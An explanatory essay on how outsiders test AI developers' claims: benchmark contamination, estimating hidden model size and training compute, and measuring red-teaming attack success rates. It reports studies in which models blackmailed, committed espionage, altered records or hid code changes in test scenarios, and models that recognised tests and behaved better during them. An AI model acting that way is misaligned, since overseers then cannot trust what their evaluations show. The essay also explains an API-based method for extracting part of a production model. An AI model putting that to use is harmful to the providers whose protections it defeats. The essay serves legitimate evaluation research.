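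OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a similar test of newer models. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from public software projects. The model writes a fix, and hidden tests check whether it works. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the details of each task and had it question three other models for up to 15 turns to try to get them to reproduce the description or the fix. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix exactly, and Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a fix, including the line numbers, when given only the task's identification number.

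GPT-5 had access to the answers, so its questions could have revealed them. OpenAI used another model to check for this and had people review the examples it published. It concluded that all three models had been trained on at least some of the problems and solutions. It did not report how many of the 500 tasks each model could reproduce or how much this training raised each model's score, so readers can't correct the published scores.

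OpenAI also found evidence of contamination in tasks with faulty tests. Some hidden tests accept a fix only if it uses a particular name that the task never mentions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Its written reasoning for one of them mentioned the required name and roughly which version of the software had introduced it. The model may have learned this from the software's release notes rather than the benchmark, but either way it had information missing from the task.

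A model's failure to complete a test question is much weaker evidence than a success. Yang and colleagues point out that a model trained on paraphrases of a test won't be able to complete the original wording. A model can also succeed by guessing if the rest of the text is predictable.

### Membership inference

Membership inference tries to determine whether a particular text was in a model's training data, often from the probability the model assigns to it. Training on a text raises that probability, so an unusually high value could be a sign that the text was in the training data. But it is hard to know how probable the text would have been without that training. A simple arithmetic problem in familiar wording is easy to predict even for a model that was never trained on it.

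Zhang and colleagues' results show that these probabilities can be misleading. The models that gave GSM8K a higher probability tended to have larger drops on GSM1k, but the relationship was weak. Of all the models they tested, the base version of Mixtral 8x22B gave GSM8K the lowest probability and the chat version gave it the highest, yet the two had similar drops. A tester who looked only at the probabilities could have concluded that only the chat version had been trained on the test questions.

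Text that appears only once is especially hard to detect. Oren and colleagues cite earlier research in which methods for detecting memorised text began to work only when the text appeared 10 to 30 times. They also cite a study in which a single copy of a test barely affected the score. The exact copies that outsiders are most likely to miss may therefore be the least harmful, but the experiments on Olmo 3 suggest that paraphrases can raise scores even when they are rare.

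### Private and renewed tests

Because contamination is hard to detect afterwards, some researchers try to prevent it by keeping the questions private. After abandoning SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, on which it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination, but it withdrew the recommendation later in 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's public tasks are broken. The best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

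A model can't score 80% on a test with 30% broken tasks unless it passes some of the broken ones. Some of these tasks have weak checks that accept an incomplete fix. For others, models may have guessed the missing requirements or known them from training. OpenAI now wants experienced programmers to write new problems specifically for testing models, as experts in various professions did for its GDPval test.

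With a private test, readers have to trust whoever holds the questions instead of the developer, as FrontierMath showed. Zhang and colleagues tried to limit this problem with GSM1k by promising to publish the test by June 2025, or sooner if models became good enough at it, and they published their testing code in the meantime. Testing a closed model also means sending the private questions to its developer. Zhang and colleagues believed that developers don't usually train on such questions, but they kept some problems in reserve in case the others leaked.

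Yang and colleagues recommend fresh exams that researchers use only once, like programming contests. These avoid most contamination, but each exam may be easier or harder than the last, so testers can only tell whether a new model is better by giving the old model the same exam. By then, the old model's developer may have withdrawn it. A computer can also generate endless questions by changing the numbers in old ones. These questions stay about as difficult as the originals, but Zhang and colleagues note that they cover only a tiny part of the subject.

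### Training a model to pass safety tests

A similar problem affects safety tests. A developer may train a model to behave well in situations that resemble the tests, and the model may then pass them without behaving any better elsewhere. Training on the questions in an arithmetic test is plainly cheating, but developers are supposed to teach models not to blackmail people, and examples of a model refusing to do so are an obvious way to teach it. A good score is informative only to the extent that the training also improves the model's behavior in other situations.

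Anthropic has studied the effect of training a model on material that resembles a test. It used its tests for what it calls agentic misalignment, in which models have resorted to blackmail and corporate espionage in made-up scenarios. After being trained to behave well in similar ethical dilemmas, a model misbehaved less often in these tests but did no better on separate automated audits that didn't resemble the training. Anthropic warned that such training makes misalignment harder to detect without substantially reducing it.

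Anthropic got better results from training on documents about the principles it wants Claude to follow and on stories about AI systems behaving admirably. The improvement carried over to situations quite unlike the training material. But OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training one model on documents about well-behaved AI made little difference in more realistic tests, where it scored about the same as after training on documents about badly behaved AI. So even when a developer describes its method in general terms, readers can't be sure it worked for that particular model.

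An outsider who sees only that a model's blackmail rate has fallen to zero can't tell which kind of training caused the fall. Writing new scenarios helps, much as GSM1k's new problems did for arithmetic. After Anthropic reported substantial progress on its original blackmail tests, researchers writing on its alignment blog tried a wider range of simulated workplaces and still found models altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript. Passing the old tests therefore didn't rule out misbehaviour in other scenarios. But nobody has matched the new scenarios to the old ones as carefully as Zhang and colleagues matched their arithmetic problems, so comparing the two failure rates can't establish how much of the improvement was real.

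A model may also learn to recognise tests in general. According to the safety researcher Alexa Pan, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much more likely than Sonnet 4 to mention in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and this seems to have made it behave better during tests. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that Anthropic found internal signals of this recognition and that they had grown stronger during training. When Anthropic suppressed them, the model misbehaved more often in some cases, but it was still at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models.

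Anthropic could run that experiment because it had the model's weights and copies from different stages of training. Outsiders with only API access can make their scenarios more realistic, but they can't switch off the model's recognition that it is being tested or find out which part of the training strengthened it. To judge whether a good safety score came from practice, they would at least need to know whether the model was trained on situations like those in the test.

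## Estimating hidden architecture, size and training compute

OpenAI left GPT-4's size, architecture and training compute out of its report, but within four months outsiders were quoting leaked figures for all three. For other closed models, outsiders have estimated these details from things a developer can't easily hide, such as its prices, how fast the model generates text and how many obscure factual questions it answers correctly. Some of these methods are almost exact, while others can be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

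| Starting point | What outsiders can estimate | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters and training tokens | Training compute | Up to 3 times either way with published inputs, up to 31 times with rumoured ones |
| Number of chips, their speed and the training time | Training compute | The same |
| Price and output speed | Number of parameters | 2 times or more |
| Answers to obscure questions | Number of parameters | About 3 times, and more if the model often refuses |
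| Scores for possible next tokens | Width of the model | Close to zero |

### Two ways to calculate training compute

Epoch AI keeps a database of notable AI models, and its *Estimation* explains how it fills in numbers that developers don't report. Epoch AI has two main ways of calculating training compute, which it measures in floating-point operations (FLOP).

One is to count the operations. Running a model on one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. That is where the rule of thumb of six operations comes from:

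C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, counting a token each time the model trains on it. A mixture-of-experts model contains many blocks of parameters, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them, so N is the number of active parameters, those that a single token uses.

The formula can also be used to estimate active parameters from compute and training tokens. Wan and colleagues report that AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 that it had used 6 × 10²³ FLOP, but gave no compute figure in 2025. If a reader had also known that the model was trained on, say, a trillion tokens, the formula would have given about 100 billion active parameters.

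The other method starts from the hardware:

C = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data from memory or from each other, so utilisation in large runs is usually between 30% and 50%. Epoch AI's worked example is ImageGPT, for which OpenAI reported about 2,500 days of work by V100 chips. At a peak speed of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and 30% utilisation, that comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

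Epoch AI had to assume both the utilisation and the number format, which affects how fast a chip can work. A wrong guess about the format can matter more than one about utilisation. For MedBERT, a medical model whose developers reported the chip and the training time but not the format, Epoch AI thinks the format could change the compute estimate by a factor of four. It therefore prefers to count operations when it has enough information.

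### The GPT-4 leak

On 10 July 2023 SemiAnalysis, a newsletter about chips and AI, published an article by Patel and Wong (2023), *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*. They wrote that they had gathered information from "many sources", whom they didn't name. Most of the article was paywalled, but its contents soon appeared on Twitter, and the GitHub user ykk648 (2023) posted a copy the next day.

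Patel and Wong believed that GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion parameters, roughly ten times as many as GPT-3, with 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each and 55 billion parameters shared by all tokens. Each token went through two experts and so used about 280 billion parameters. They also believed that OpenAI had trained the model on about 13 trillion tokens, going through the text twice and the code four times, and that training had taken 90 to 100 days on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips at 32% to 36% utilisation.

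Those details are enough to calculate the training compute both ways. An A100 has a peak speed of 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and the second calculation uses the middle of each reported range:

- **From the model and data:** 6 × 280 billion × 13 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP
- **From the hardware:** 25,000 × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ × 0.34 × 95 days × 86,400 seconds ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The match between the two results shows that the figures are consistent, but it isn't independent confirmation, because every input except the chip's speed comes from the same article. Patel and Wong, or one of their sources, may have calculated one of the inputs from the others. For example, someone who knew the number of chips, the training time and the size of the model could have used the formulas to calculate the number of tokens, and the results would then have to agree.

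Checking the figures against one another can still reveal mistakes. The article gives the computation needed to generate one token as about 560 "TFLOPs", or trillion operations, but two operations for each of 280 billion parameters is 560 billion, a thousand times less. It also gives an estimated training cost of $63 million at $1 per chip-hour, which would pay for 25,000 chips running for 105 days, slightly longer than the 90 to 100 days reported. The first discrepancy is probably a unit error and the second could be rounding, so neither is a strong reason to doubt the leak.

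Other rumours disagreed about the details. In March 2023 the news site Semafor reported that GPT-4 had one trillion parameters, according to LifeArchitect.ai's page *GPT-4*. In June George Hotz, a hacker who founded a self-driving company, said the model consisted of eight experts of 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in total. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) called this rumour credible, partly because other AI experts had vouched for it. One of them, Soumith Chintala, a founder of the programming library PyTorch, wrote that he "might have heard the same".

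Hotz's total parameter count is very close to Patel and Wong's, but his layout would change the compute estimate. If each token went through two of his larger experts, at least 440 billion parameters would be active, and training on 13 trillion tokens would take about 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, over 50% more than under Patel and Wong's layout. It is also hard to know how much weight to give the agreement on total size, since the people repeating the number may all have heard it from the same person.

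Epoch AI labels each estimate in its database by how far off it could be. "Confident" means that Epoch AI is 90% sure the true value is within a factor of 3 of the estimate. The factor is 10 for "Likely" and 31 for "Speculative". Epoch AI rates its compute estimate for GPT-4 as Speculative because it depends on secondhand reports. With that label, the 90% range for an estimate of 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP is about 7 × 10²³ to 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

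### Size from price and speed

A model's speed gives some indication of its size. To generate each token, the chips have to read every active parameter from memory, so a larger model is slower on the same hardware.

Patel and Wong used this to explain why GPT-4 couldn't be an ordinary model, in which every token uses all the parameters. If such a model has a trillion parameters of two bytes each, generating a token requires reading two trillion bytes. An H100, a faster chip than the A100, can read about three trillion bytes a second, so a server with eight of them could generate at most 12 tokens a second for one user, and in practice fewer. Patel and Wong wanted about 33 tokens a second, to keep up with the fastest readers. OpenAI was offering GPT-4 at a comfortable reading speed, on older chips, for six cents per thousand tokens. A mixture-of-experts model can do this because it doesn't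 use most of its parameters for any given token.

Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, applied similar reasoning to GPT-4's successors. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for the original GPT-4, $30 for GPT-4 Turbo and $10 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o also generated 100 to 150 tokens a second, compared with at most 55 for GPT-4 Turbo. Erdil used an internal Epoch AI model of what it costs to run AI on rented chips. He estimated that a scaled-down GPT-4 would have to be about an eighth of the original's size, or around 200 billion parameters, to reach GPT-4o's speed at a profit.

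By the same method, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at $15 per million tokens and about 60 tokens a second, probably had around 400 billion.

Erdil warned that the GPT-4o estimate could easily be off by a factor of two. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the company's profit margin, and a developer could make a model cheaper by storing its parameters less precisely or by serving more customers at once on the same chips. The estimate also starts from the leaked figure of 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4, so it isn't independent evidence and would be wrong if the leak was wrong.

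Prices are more useful for ruling out extreme claims. Before GPT-4 came out, a rumour spread online that it would have 100 trillion parameters. Erdil calculated that a scaled-up GPT-4 of that size would cost about $3,000 per million output tokens to run, even on the better chips of late 2024, and would generate only 10 to 20 tokens a second. If the rumour were true, OpenAI would have been selling GPT-4 at a fiftieth of that cost.

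### Size from what a model knows

A model can calculate the answer to an arithmetic problem, but it can recall the year an obscure museum opened only if its parameters store that date. Experiments suggest that each parameter can hold only two to four bits of factual knowledge, so a model that can recall more obscure facts should have more parameters.

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, turned this into a method of estimating size. The test has 1,400 questions in seven levels of difficulty. Many ask when an institution was founded. Others name a computer scientist and ask for that person's field and one paper, system, institution or co-author connected with their work. Li gave the test to 93 open-weight models of known size and fitted a line to the results:

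A = α × log₁₀(N) + β

Li fitted the line A = α log₁₀ N + β, where A is the share of questions answered correctly, N is the total number of parameters in billions, and α and β are constants. Li found that α was about 0.159, so a model with ten times as many parameters scores about 16 percentage points higher. To estimate the size of a closed model, Li found its score on the line and read off N.

Small changes in the score make a large difference to the estimated size. On this line, doubling a model's parameters raises its score by about five points, so a scoring flaw that lowers the score by five points roughly halves the estimate.

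The first version of the paper, from April 2026, had serious flaws of this kind. It estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters, a number that spread on Twitter. Two researchers reran Li's code for a LessWrong post, *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, and found that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers, for example because several researchers shared a name.

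They also found a problem with the penalty for wrong answers. Small models guess a lot, so the penalty often pushed their score on a difficulty level below zero. The paper said these scores stayed negative, but the code raised them to zero. This made small models look better than they were and flattened the line, so a good score corresponded to a much larger model. With both problems fixed, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion. The two researchers didn't trust that number either and presented it as evidence that the method was unreliable.

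Li replied that AI agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days, and that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. Li also listed estimates for GPT-5.5 ranging from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters, depending on which reasonable choices were made about scoring and about which open models to use to fit the line.

The revised paper drops the penalty, removes 89 doubtful questions and gives ranges:

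| Model | Questions answered correctly | Estimated parameters | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 4.7 trillion | 1.5 to 15.1 trillion |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.5% | 3.5 trillion | 1.1 to 11.2 trillion |
| Grok-4 | 76.6% | 2.0 trillion | 0.6 to 6.3 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 236 billion | 74 to 753 billion |

Even these ranges may be too narrow for the largest models, because only two of the open models Li used to fit the line had more than a trillion parameters. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.8 is also probably far too low. The older Opus 4.6 came out at about 1.3 trillion parameters on the same test, and Li doesn't think Anthropic's models have since shrunk by four-fifths. Models after Opus 4.6 refuse to answer much more often, and the test counts a refusal as a fact the model doesn't know, which lowers the estimate.

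The method has also produced large errors on models whose size is public. It estimated Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion parameters, at about 18 billion, and Nvidia's Nemotron-70B at about 490 billion.

Li's scores for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, 68.6% and 65.4%, offer a rough check on the leak and on Erdil's price-based estimate. On Li's line, GPT-4 has about 620 billion parameters, compared with 1.8 trillion in the leak, and GPT-4o has about 390 billion, compared with Erdil's 200 billion. That would make GPT-4 about 1.6 times the size of GPT-4o, rather than nine times. But Li's ranges run from about a third of each estimate to three times it, which is just wide enough to include the other two figures, so the scores don't rule out either.

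### The width of a model, from its output scores

In March 2024, two papers independently showed how to measure one number inside a closed model almost exactly: *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues) and *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta).

The number is the model's width. Before choosing the next token, a language model sums up the text so far as a list of numbers, and the width is the length of that list. The last layer multiplies the list by a fixed table of parameters to score every token in the vocabulary. GPT-4 has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, while widths are usually a few thousand. Computing so many scores from a much shorter list leaves a pattern in the scores that outsiders can detect.

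Suppose a tiny model has a width of two and knows only three words. It sums up any text as two numbers, a and b. It gives "cat" the score a, "dog" the score b and "fish" the score a + b. Three prompts might produce these scores:

| Prompt | cat | dog | fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Third | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The third row is twice the first plus three times the second. The scores for any other prompt will also be a mixture of the first two rows, because the model has only two numbers to vary. Someone who sees only the scores can count two independent rows and conclude that the width is two. In linear algebra terms, the scores lie in a space whose dimension equals the width.

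For a real model, the outsider sends several thousand prompts. Rounding errors keep later rows from being perfect mixtures of the earlier ones, so the outsider looks for a sharp drop in how much each new row adds, which comes once the number of rows passes the width. Carlini and colleagues tried this on six open models and got within one of the true width on five. For the smallest version of GPT-2 they got 757, and they found that the model uses only 757 of its 768 dimensions.

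A commercial API doesn't return the full list of scores, so both teams had to rebuild it. OpenAI's API showed the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens. It also had a setting called logit bias, which let customers raise or lower the scores of particular tokens. The researchers added a large bonus to four unlikely tokens, which pushed them into the top five beside the token that was already most likely. They then subtracted the bonus to find how the four original scores compared with that token's score. Repeating this with different tokens gave them the whole list.

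With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues measured the widths of five OpenAI models. The older models ada, babbage and babbage-002 had widths of 1,024, 2,048 and 1,536, and each measurement cost a dollar or two. For ada and babbage, they also recovered the whole last layer, apart from an unavoidable ambiguity in how its numbers are arranged, for $4 and $12. Measuring two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost about $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right, but asked the team not to publish those for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

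Finlayson and colleagues published an estimate for a later version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Their measurement gave a width between 4,600 and 4,650, but they guessed that the true value was 4,096, because developers traditionally choose powers of two and a few hundred corrupted answers would have inflated the result. The first reason is weak, since babbage-002's width, 1,536, is not a power of two.

The width alone doesn't determine a model's size. In an ordinary transformer the number of parameters is roughly

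N ≈ 12 × layers × width²

A transformer's parameter count is roughly 12 × layers × width². For the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers and a width of 1,600, this gives 1.47 billion parameters, close to the true 1.5 billion. For a model with a width of 4,096, it gives 6.4 billion with 32 layers and 12.9 billion with 64, so width alone does not determine size. Finlayson and colleagues guessed that GPT-3.5 Turbo had about 7 billion active parameters because most known models of that width do, but they added that the total could be much higher if it was a mixture-of-experts model.

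The same measurement could help outsiders notice when a developer changes a model without announcing it. If the scores change but still lie in the same space, the developer has probably changed a hidden instruction or retrained only part of the model. If the space itself has changed, the developer has probably retrained the whole model. Finlayson and colleagues hoped that developers would continue to allow this measurement so that customers could check what they were getting.

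OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the method or make it more expensive. The method costs about ten times as much if customers can't use logit bias and see log-probabilities in the same request. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that, for a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo, hiding the log-probabilities altogether would raise the cost of mapping the space from about $500 to $16,000. Removing logit bias would stop every version of the method known at the time.

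These restrictions also hinder other kinds of scrutiny. In 2023 OpenAI had already stopped customers from getting log-probabilities for text they submitted. Testers need these to find out whether a model has memorised the order of a benchmark's questions. A developer could also fake a model's width. Carlini and colleagues showed how to add meaningless dimensions to the last layer, so that a GPT-2 model with a width of 768 appeared to have a width of 1,024.

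### Clues about training data from the tokenizer

Outsiders can learn something about hidden training data from the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Developers often publish it because customers pay by the token and want to count tokens in advance.

Most tokenizers start with single characters and merge them into longer tokens. A program finds the pair of tokens that occurs most often in a large sample of text, merges it into a new token, and repeats this thousands of times. The finished tokenizer lists the merges in order, and the order depends on the sample. Jonathan Hayase, one of Carlini's co-authors, and other colleagues realised that they could infer the sample's mix of languages and computer code from this order.

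Suppose one pair of letters occurs 30 times per thousand in English and 10 times in French, while another occurs 15 times in English and 25 times in French. If s is the share of English in the sample, the first pair occurs 10 + 20s times per thousand and the second 25 − 10s times. If the tokenizer merged the first pair earlier, then 10 + 20s must be greater than 25 − 10s, so more than half of the sample was English. One merge gives only a loose bound like this, but thousands of them together can narrow the estimate considerably.

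This gives the proportions of broad categories the researcher thought to include and can't identify particular books or websites. A developer may also build its tokenizer from a different sample than the model's training data, or reuse an old tokenizer for a new model.

### Why GPT-5 probably took less compute than GPT-4.5

When a developer discloses almost nothing, Epoch AI sometimes estimates training compute from benchmark scores. It takes models whose compute is known, fits an S-shaped curve relating compute to score on each benchmark, and finds the compute that would usually produce the closed model's scores. It checks the curves by testing how well they predict results left out of the fit. It also tries to use models whose developers were about equally efficient, because a better training method can produce the same score with less compute.

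Training efficiency can change quickly. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, although it was better at many useful tasks. Each earlier generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much compute as the one before.

Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute on the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, as on all later stages combined. New methods for training models to reason then made the later stages far more productive. Epoch AI estimates, very roughly, that these methods let a developer get the same performance with a tenth of the first-stage compute. In its example, the first stage falls from $200 million to $20 million, while the later stages still cost $2 million. Epoch AI thinks that competition left OpenAI too little time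 to apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, so the company used a smaller one.

Estimating GPT-5's compute by comparing its benchmark scores with those of older models could therefore have given a figure about ten times too high.

The finding also depends on what counts as training compute. Epoch AI counts only the final training run. If experiments are included, GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's spending on computing for research and training was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. A developer may also use a large model to write training text for a smaller one, and it isn't obvious whether the large model's training should count toward the smaller one's total.

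In 2026 Epoch AI began to publish estimates for whole companies, which avoid some of these problems of definition. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) describes a tool that estimates how much computing capacity five leading developers use for research, training and serving customers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's share of the world's operating AI computing capacity at about 10% to 15% at the end of 2025. Such figures show what a company had the capacity to train, but not how much computing it used for any one model.

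### What the estimates are good for

Rough estimates are good enough for studying long-term trends. Epoch AI finds that the compute behind the largest training runs has grown about fivefold each year. At that rate, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of 3 puts a model about eight months too early or too late on the trend. An error by a factor of 31 shifts it by about two years, which matters for a single model but much less for a trend that covers a decade and dozens of models.

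The estimates also help governments judge how many models a legal threshold will cover. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that by the end of 2028, between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, and between 45 and 148 will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 was the first model to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, in February 2025, and expects about 30 models to have done so by the start of 2027.

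An outside estimate may not settle whether a model close to a compute threshold is above or below it. The leaked figures put GPT-4 at about twice the EU's threshold, but Epoch AI's range for a Speculative estimate starts well below the threshold. In its transparency index, Stanford CRFM asked developers to report their compute to one significant figure, such as 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer could take that number from its own records, and it would be more precise than any of the outside estimates of GPT-4's compute.

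Cost estimates have similar limits. The $63 million figure for GPT-4 is a reasonable guide to what a competitor would have paid to rent the chips for one successful run. It leaves out failed runs, experiments, data and salaries, and Patel and Wong thought the true cost was much higher.

Knowing a model's compute isn't enough to tell how capable it is. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any previous model, but assessments didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

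The leak supplies one of the details missing from OpenAI's claim that it predicted GPT-4's loss. If GPT-4 took 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, then a model at one ten-thousandth on OpenAI's chart took 2.2 × 10²¹, and outsiders could place a model of their own on the chart's compute axis. But they still couldn't measure its loss on OpenAI's private test.

Even exact figures for size and compute would do little to help outsiders check safety claims. To find out whether OpenAI's safety training caused GPT-4's 82% reduction in harmful answers, they would still need a version of the model without that training. Size and compute also can't distinguish Claude Fable 5 from Claude Mythos 5, which have the same parameters but different safeguards.

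## Testing safety claims from outside

Outsiders can test a claim like OpenAI's even without a version of GPT-4 from before its safety training. They can prompt the released product and count how often it does something it shouldn't. They can also try the same method on a model whose developers have published how they built it, and see whether it works there.

In red teaming, testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. They often report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled. That rate depends on who grades the answers, which requests the testers chose and how many times they asked.

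### How the grader changes the rate

Testers with thousands of answers to judge usually grade them automatically, for example with a list of refusal phrases, a classifier trained to spot unsafe text, or a language model given written instructions. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, ran eight such graders on the same 1,040 answers from two of Meta's Llama models. One of the researchers also labelled every answer by hand. A model's attack success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the grader, and two of the graders differed on which model was safer.

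| Grader | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The HarmBench classifier missed 14 Llama 3 answers that contained misinformation, such as fake reviews. OpenAI's tool looks only at the answer, not the request. It flagged 32 Llama 3 answers that were probably refusals, mostly because they mentioned bombs or other weapons, and these flags counted against the model.

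Some disagreements were about what harm means. When asked for fake news, Llama 3 wrote an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Two graders flagged it for violence, and two others treated it as parody. The human labels come from one person, so they don't settle such cases either. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that the team reviewed, five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none.

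In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight language models sort the same 900 answers into refusals, evasions, compliance and gibberish. The share they counted as compliance ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. On a second set of 900 answers, one small grader found no compliance but still agreed with the reference grader on 78% of the answers, because most were plain refusals, which are easy to recognise. It labelled most of the harmful answers as evasions, often because they gave the harmful details within a story or a historical account.

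A developer who chose that grader could honestly report a rate of zero. Leaving out the three smallest graders narrows the range on the first set to 12.2%–24.8%, but the highest rate is still about twice the lowest. Bin Safi recommends publishing the number of answers in each category, because readers who saw a count of zero beside hundreds of evasions would know to look at the evasions themselves.

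Graders' mistakes matter most when harmful answers are rare. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the relationship:

measured rate = (share of harmful answers caught × true rate) + (share of harmless answers wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate))

Suppose a model gives harmful answers 5% of the time, and the grader catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. The measured rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.05 × 95%, or 9.25%, nearly twice the true one. If a second model has the same true rate but the grader wrongly flags only 1% of its harmless answers, its measured rate is 5.45%, so it looks far safer than the first. Something similar happened with Anthropic's Claude 2.1, because two graders frequently mistook its distinctive way of responding safely for compliance.

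### Which requests, and how many tries

A model may refuse nearly everything on one subject and very little on another. In *Unpredictable Safety* (2026), open-weight models complied with 14.7% of trafficking requests and 85.7% of surveillance requests. A test with nine trafficking requests for every surveillance request would give an overall compliance rate of about 22%, and a test with the opposite mix would give about 79%. Grading probably doesn't explain the difference, because a second grader agreed with the first on 95% of a sample.

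Some requests that researchers treat as harmful are harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 requests that other researchers had written to violate AI companies' usage policies, and found questions about how to succeed on adult dating apps and how adult websites charge for subscriptions. Ten of the requests were about political activities. The earlier researchers had reported that OpenAI's models often complied with these despite the company's rules, but Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering only one of them would clearly break the rules.

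The number of tries can matter even more. A model may refuse a request nine times and fulfil it the tenth. If each try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each try has a 1% chance of success, 392 tries have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because a well-known paper had compared a method that got up to 392 tries per request with a rival that got one. The paper reported success rates of 89% for the first method and 31% for the rival, and concluded that the first was better. It might be, but the extra tries could account for much of the gap.

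Both ways of counting are valid. One try shows what a casual user is likely to get, while many tries show what a determined user can get. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that testing each request only once puts 7.6% of requests in the wrong category, and it recommends at least three tries per request.

Three tries are far too few to find rare failures. If a model gives no harmful answers in n independent tries, its true rate of harmful answers could plausibly be as high as 3/n. After 1,000 tries without a harmful answer, the rate could therefore be 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 harmful answers a day for a product that gets a million such requests a day. More tries reduce this uncertainty, but only for requests like those in the test. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) cites research in which models' safety didn't carry over to prompts with the same meaning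 but a different structure. Repeating the original prompt another thousand times wouldn't reveal that.

### A rate for the whole product

Even a well-designed test measures the whole product, which includes the model, its standing instructions and any filters around it. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 protein-design tasks. The tasks came in groups of three that differed only in how dangerous the target protein was. The models' refusal rates ranged from under 1% to about 95%. Across all models, about 30% of answers were refusals, or 47% counting empty, irrelevant and only partly helpful answers.

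Before every question, the team told the model that it was a helpful research assistant in computational biology. They then tried four other wordings of this instruction on five of the models. The two Claude models' refusal rates changed by at most 6.7 percentage points, but those of the other three changed by between 27 and 87 points. A customer who writes a different instruction may therefore see quite different behavior from that in the published test.

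Claude's steadiness may come largely from a filter outside the model. Weidener and colleagues also sent each model 15 requests that any safe product should refuse, five times each. All four Claude models refused every time, and the filter produced every refusal. This is good evidence that Anthropic's product blocks such requests, but it isn't evidence about the models' safety training, because the test doesn't show how they would have answered without the filter.

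A high refusal rate isn't necessarily a sign of safety either, because a model that refused everything would score 100%. Weidener and colleagues therefore subtracted each model's refusal rate on harmless tasks from its rate on the riskiest ones. By this measure xAI's Grok 4.20 was the best, although it ranked seventh for refusals overall. Claude Opus 4.7 did 65% worse than earlier versions without getting any better at refusing risky requests, which means it refused more harmless tasks.

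### Permission to test

To test whether a product gives harmful answers, outside researchers have to ask for them, and the company's terms may forbid that. The company could close their accounts in the middle of a study or sue them. Researchers who depend on access to the product therefore have a reason to avoid the tests most likely to embarrass the company.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) asked companies to make two voluntary commitments. The legal commitment would protect good-faith research in the public interest, as long as the researchers followed established practice for disclosing security flaws. The technical commitment would protect their accounts from termination. Meta and Anthropic already offered some legal protection, but each kept the sole right to decide who had acted in good faith. The proposal's most important condition is that companies give up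 this sole right, because they shouldn't judge their own critics.

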